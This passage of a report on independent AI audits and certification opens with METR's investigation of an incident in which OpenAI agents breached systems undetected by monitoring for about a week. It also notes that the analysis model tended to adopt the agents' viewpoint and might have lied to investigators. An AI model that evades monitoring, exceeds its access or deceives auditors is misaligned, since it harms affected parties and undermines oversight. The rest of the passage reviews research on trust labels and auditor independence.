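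The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. On the first two visits, they had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in this evidence in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether they had the record of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had records for the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could use the same method whenever a company chooses the evidence.

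Several of the most important questions were outside the investigators' scope: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI added the question of whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was reasonable to ask, and the test does seem to have contributed, since an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible. But the question drew attention to a test that other people had designed, while OpenAI's own safeguards stayed out of scope.

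The public learned about those safeguards from the company. According to Forlini, OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring was inadequate and that the company did not know about the breach for about a week, so OpenAI was not hiding everything unfavourable. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they have the same conflict of interest as hired auditors.

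The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used the free computing to analyse them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model. It made errors, some of which the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. A company that supplies an auditor's tools can therefore affect the result without meaning to. Where possible, the auditor should repeat a sample of the analysis with another developer's model.

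METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Although they had refused a fee, they still had a reason not to upset the company, because they needed it and its competitors to invite them again.

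Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to the terms. One thought the method would "fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. METR wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

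The findings about the agents deserve a fair amount of trust, since the investigators checked their evidence and published its limits. But the inquiry is a poor model for deciding whether a company behaved responsibly, because the company chose which days the investigators could examine, which an airline cannot do after a crash.

### Which remedies would help

The Gujarat reforms could apply to hiring software almost unchanged, because there are many vendors and any competent auditor could run the main test. A regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each vendor at random. Vendors would pay into a fund, with larger vendors paying more, and auditors would receive a fixed fee from it. If a second auditor repeated one audit in five, at half the cost of a full audit, the repeats would add only 10% to the total cost.

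The details would need protection from lobbying. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors and ban many conflicts of interest. But another clause lists audits that a project's own developer assigns, which could let developers choose their own auditors again. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

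Random assignment is harder for frontier AI, because very few teams can do the work and a draw might pick one that has never tested such a model. An oversight body could instead choose a qualified team, after hearing any objections about security or conflicts of interest, and pay it from a levy on developers. This would give the choice of examiner to a public body that answers to politicians, so the body should publish its reasons for each choice.

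Other remedies limit particular temptations. A cooling-off period stops an auditor from being lenient with a company that she hopes will hire her. US law generally requires a year's gap before a member of a public company's audit team can take a senior financial job there. The same rule would be sensible for AI, but a much longer gap could discourage good engineers from becoming auditors. Compulsory rotation seems weaker, because an auditor who must leave a client after three years still needs new clients, and potential clients can see how lenient she was with the last one.

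Accreditation did not prevent either of the older failures. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, and TÜV was an officially designated body. Accreditors can confirm that an auditing firm has qualified staff and a conflict-of-interest policy, but they need to repeat some of the firm's tests to learn whether its reports are true.

American financial auditors have had such an overseer since 2002. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. The inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure is still high for a mature profession with strict rules, and an overseer that only checked qualifications would not have found it. Duflo and colleagues note that the law that created the overseer left companies free to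 choose their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

A simple rule from finance would help even where companies keep choosing their own auditors. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, who can publicly dispute the company's account. If AI developers had to do the same, they could not quietly replace an auditor who had found a serious fault.

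Researchers whom nobody hired are the remaining check. They have no contract to lose, but a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. A US federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the federal computer fraud law, but a company can still ban researchers or sue them for breach of contract. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to punish good-faith safety research. A legal guarantee would be better, because a company can withdraw a promise after an embarrassing result. Outside researchers usually see only a system's outputs, so they can't replace an auditor who has deeper access, but they can show that the auditor's report is wrong.

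Designers can make all of this easier by making sure any auditor can be replaced. If only one firm knows how to use the CV company's test interface, nobody else can check that firm's work, and it will be expensive for the company to accept an auditor chosen by somebody else. The company should use a documented interface and leave the frozen system, the test scripts and the raw results with an outside custodian for at least a year. A second auditor could then repeat the audit without asking the company or the first auditor for anything.

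## Whether certificates earn trust that is deserved

A certificate from an independent auditor doesn't help the head of personnel at the furniture maker if she ignores it, and it does harm if she believes it and the system is poor. Nearly all the research on AI certificates has studied whether people trust certified systems more, which researchers can find out by showing people mock products. Finding out whether certified systems are better requires testing the systems themselves.

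### Experiments with labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, used a real label that a Swiss foundation awards to digital services. To get it, a service must meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In the survey, 302 Swiss adults each picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had it.

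| | Trust before | Trust after | Willingness to use before | Willingness to use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The increases were small to medium, at 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations. People still trusted a labelled system for hiring or diagnosis less than an unlabelled one for music or route planning. The study also had no control group. The same people gave ratings before and after hearing about the label, all within 15 minutes, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

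de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed this by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, participants imagined applying for a job through "MyJob", an AI system that decides whom to interview. A label for "trustworthy AI" raised both their trust and their intention to use such systems, and a version that listed seven requirements worked better than a plain one.

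The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.63 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment, but by only about 0.8 points in the third. The later figure is probably the better guide, because the third experiment's 846 participants were chosen to resemble the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, while the earlier participants were recruited through social media and personal messages. Even that figure may be too high, because participants knew almost nothing about the system except that experts had found it trustworthy.

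Other experiments found no general effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Each person was assigned one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI certified by the testing company TÜV, an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, or a certified human.

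Average trust in the three AI advisers was almost the same, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5. People gave the unchecked AI €51,673 on average, the certified one €54,454 and the proven one €56,020. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 130 people in each group and such varied answers, the experiment would often have missed a true difference of less than about €11,000, so a modest effect is still possible.

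The results probably differ partly because of wording. Tausch and colleagues' description of the certified adviser included a warning that certification did not ensure the system worked correctly. The warning accurately describes what a process certificate means, but it may have cancelled the certificate's effect on trust. If so, labels raise trust most when they omit what certification does not guarantee.

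*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal from a new, unknown certifier will therefore probably do little to raise trust at first.

The adjective a certificate uses can affect how people see the system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it did make them see the AI as more benevolent. A certifier of CV-screening software would do better to name the property it tested, such as equal shortlisting rates for men and women.

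### What people want a label to tell them

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who liked the label mainly because it addressed their worries about personal data. However, it gave no figures for how often the AI was right. One interviewee wanted to know whether a system was correct 99% of the time or only 80%, and some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also pointed out that the label did not explain why the auditors had thought it acceptable to use AI for the task.

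Fairness was the hardest criterion to convey. The definition of security matched what 11 of the 12 participants had in mind, but the definition of "fair user interaction" did so for only two. A job applicant might think the phrase means that the software judges her on merit, when the criteria behind it cover equal treatment of users and price discrimination.

Earlier web seals had the same problem. Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good.

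In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% thought it addressed their concerns. Many people would therefore choose a labelled system even though the label leaves out something they care about. The label also lasts three years, and in that time the CV system gets about 36 monthly updates and two audits.

### What people say and what they do

Large surveys show strong support for outside checks. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI, but about 83% said they would be more willing if there were assurances such as human oversight, monitoring and independent verification. In a Gallup survey of Americans the same year, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, far more than wanted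 the government or the companies to do it.

The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about whether companies should certify themselves or involve a third party, and some remarks were sceptical of regulation in general. One interviewee wanted a central scheme so that companies could not each invent their own label.

People can tell a pollster they want independent testing without having to act on it. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Yet in their own experiment, which used imaginary money, certification made no clear difference to how much people handed over.

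In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Certificates are meant to raise trust, so the result may not carry over to them. But it shows that a change in trust ratings is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

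Once people have used a system, its performance gives them better evidence than a label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an academic experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. People whose certified system performed badly felt more let down, which lowered their trust further.

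The head of personnel could learn from experience in this way, at least about the candidates the CV system shortlists. Applicants never use the system themselves, so their only impression of it may come from the certificate.

### Explanations compared with certificates

Explanations can also earn undeserved trust, as the loan-decision experiment described earlier showed. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and people were no more accurate than when they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing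 its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI system. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made the suggested route quicker to check. Similarly, a recruiter could check the explanation "no forklift licence listed" by glancing at the CV, but a chart of how 40 factors contributed to a score would be much harder to check.

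A certificate may help someone who reviews applicants' scores choose between two vendors. But it is the same for every applicant, so it gives the reviewer no reason to doubt one score more than another. OwnYourAI reports that certification led people to follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often. That would be a real benefit only if they did not also follow more of the wrong advice.

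Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives one group an explanation and another the result of an outside check, then compares their decisions. Nicolas Scharowski's doctoral dissertation covers both explanations and labels, but in separate studies. Tausch and colleagues compared a certificate with a proof, neither of which included an explanation of how the adviser chose investments. People who read about the proof still felt they understood how the adviser worked better than people given no assurance did (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). An outside check, like a poor explanation, can apparently give people a false sense of understanding.

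### When the certified sites were the worse ones

The best-known evidence on whether a seal identifies trustworthy companies comes from *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman. It studied TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites, by matching its member list against existing automated tests of more than 500,000 popular sites for spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when the comparison was limited to complex commercial sites. Members of BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

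TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped its promised yearly re-check more than 1,000 times. But a lax check alone would make a seal uninformative. Adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply, explains how certified sites could end up worse than the rest:

1. Customers cannot tell good companies from bad ones, so they look for a sign. *AI Certification* (2021) presents this gap in knowledge as the reason to have certificates.
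2. A well-known, careful company already has customers' trust and gains little from a seal. A dubious company gains a lot.
3. The seal is cheap and the check is weak, so a dubious company can get it without changing anything.
4. Dubious companies therefore apply more often. The certifier earns a fee from each and has little reason to refuse them.
5. Customers go on trusting the seal because they rarely learn how its holders behave.

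Suppose 1,000 vendors sell hiring software, and 100 of them sell a faulty product. If 40% of the vendors with faulty products and 20% of the rest apply for a certificate, the certifier gets 40 applicants with faulty products and 180 with sound ones.

| Certifier's test | Certified vendors | Faulty, among certified | Faulty, among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everyone | 220 | 18.2% | 7.7% |
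| Catches 80% of faulty products and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones | 179 | 4.5% | 11.2% |

A buyer who ignores certificates has a 10% risk of choosing a faulty product. With the weak test, insisting on a certificate raises that risk to 18.2%. A certificate lowers the risk only if faulty vendors are less likely than sound ones to get it. Here, 19% of sound vendors get one (20% × 95%). To certify fewer than 19% of faulty vendors, the test must fail more than 52.5% of those that apply.

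One remedy is to require every vendor to apply. That would end adverse selection among applicants, and buyers could learn something from even a fairly weak test. The other remedy is a test that a faulty product is likely to fail. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which describes the approach of the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA, recommends defining where the system will be used, setting minimum performance according to the risk, and testing the final model on independent random samples. For CV software, the samples would be real applications for the kinds of job it will handle. The approach is sound, but it comes from a company that sells such certificates, and the paper gives no evidence that the certified systems fail less often.

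Edelman's result is old, and his tests measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices. About 95% of the certified sites passed his tests. But AI certificates could easily have the same problem, since many are voluntary, the applicant pays, and some are issued without testing the product.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants that had a green, yellow or red trustworthiness label, or no label. They rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. If labels were voluntary, the maker of a product with a red rating could leave the label off, and customers might judge the product as if it had a yellow one.

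De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had just seen a certified system trusted the competence of the next, explicitly uncertified system 0.30 points less than people who had not seen a certified one. A small vendor with a sound product that can't afford certification could therefore lose business to a vendor with a worse but certified product.

### Inspection and certification in other fields

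There is good evidence that inspection can improve safety. In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were not picked, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because random selection removed adverse selection and the inspectors could impose fines, the study supports compulsory checks with penalties.

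Voluntary certificates have worked too. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety. The American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, the opposite of Edelman's finding, and after certification their injuries fell by about another 20%. This counts against the bleakest reading of Michael Power's argument, since a certificate for management procedures seems to have improved safety itself. But injuries are easy to count and employers pay for them through insurance, whereas a vendor whose software wrongly rejects applicants bears almost none of the harm.

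A less encouraging study from 2018 compared more than four million patients at American hospitals that had either private accreditation or a review by state inspectors. Within 30 days, 10.2% of patients at the accredited hospitals had died, compared with 10.6% at the others, a difference too small to show that accreditation was better. The study had no group of unchecked hospitals for comparison.

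Research on restaurant hygiene grades shows why early results should be treated with caution. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles restaurants had to post their inspection grades. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region explained the apparent improvement.

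### How the predictions about trust have fared

The experiments fit part of Knowles and Richards's model. Labels can raise trust among people who know nothing about how a system works, and more so when people trust the issuer. But the model's main prediction, that visible enforcement raises trust more than explanations do, remains untested. The model also requires a genuine audit behind a certificate, but Pfeuffer's labels had none, and trust still rose from red to green. At least in the short run, people cannot tell a genuine certificate from an empty one. The let-down that OwnYourAI describes suggests that empty certificates may reduce trust later, if people find out.

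Powers and colleagues expect oversight to work better where the public is well informed. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. But Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random, so the better-informed people were the most misled. Knowledge of AI does not help much unless people can also find out how the certifier reached its result. Powers and colleagues also expect certificates to work worse for products that change quickly, but none of the label experiments tested this.

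O'Neill's standard is the most useful of the three because it requires trust to rise in sound systems and fall in faulty ones. Pfeuffer's labels show that people can raise or lower their trust accordingly if a scheme publishes bad results as well as good ones. They can't do this with a pass-only certificate, because a vendor that failed looks the same as one that never applied. Whether the trust is deserved then depends on how accurate the grades are, which no experiment on AI labels has measured.

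### A study that would settle it

The most important measurement is the difference between how much people rely on sound systems and how much they rely on faulty ones. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| | Buyers who choose a sound system when offered it | Buyers who choose a faulty system when offered it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Certificate that any vendor can get | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
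| Certificate with a demanding test | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

The existing experiments would count both certificates as successes for the sound system, because trust rises. Only the demanding one helps buyers choose.

Researchers could run this study with personnel managers who are choosing hiring software for a real trial. They would first test the systems secretly to learn which were sound, then give the managers an explanation of each system, its certification result, both or neither. They would record which systems the managers chose and how often recruiters overruled wrong scores and right ones. This would provide the missing comparison between explanations and outside checks.

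A second experiment could test whether certification improves the products by adding random assignment to the before-and-after paired-CV tests suggested earlier. Among vendors that want a certificate, a random half would go through the process now and the rest a year later. Researchers would also test vendors that never applied, to see whether better or worse companies seek certificates. If 30% of uncertified vendors failed the test and certification cut this to 15%, the study would need about 120 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few countries have that many vendors of hiring software, so the researchers might have to recruit internationally, or compare the size of the gap between men and women instead of counting passes and failures. They should also repeat the test after six months of updates, since a vendor may prepare carefully for the certifier's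 visit and then return to its earlier practices.
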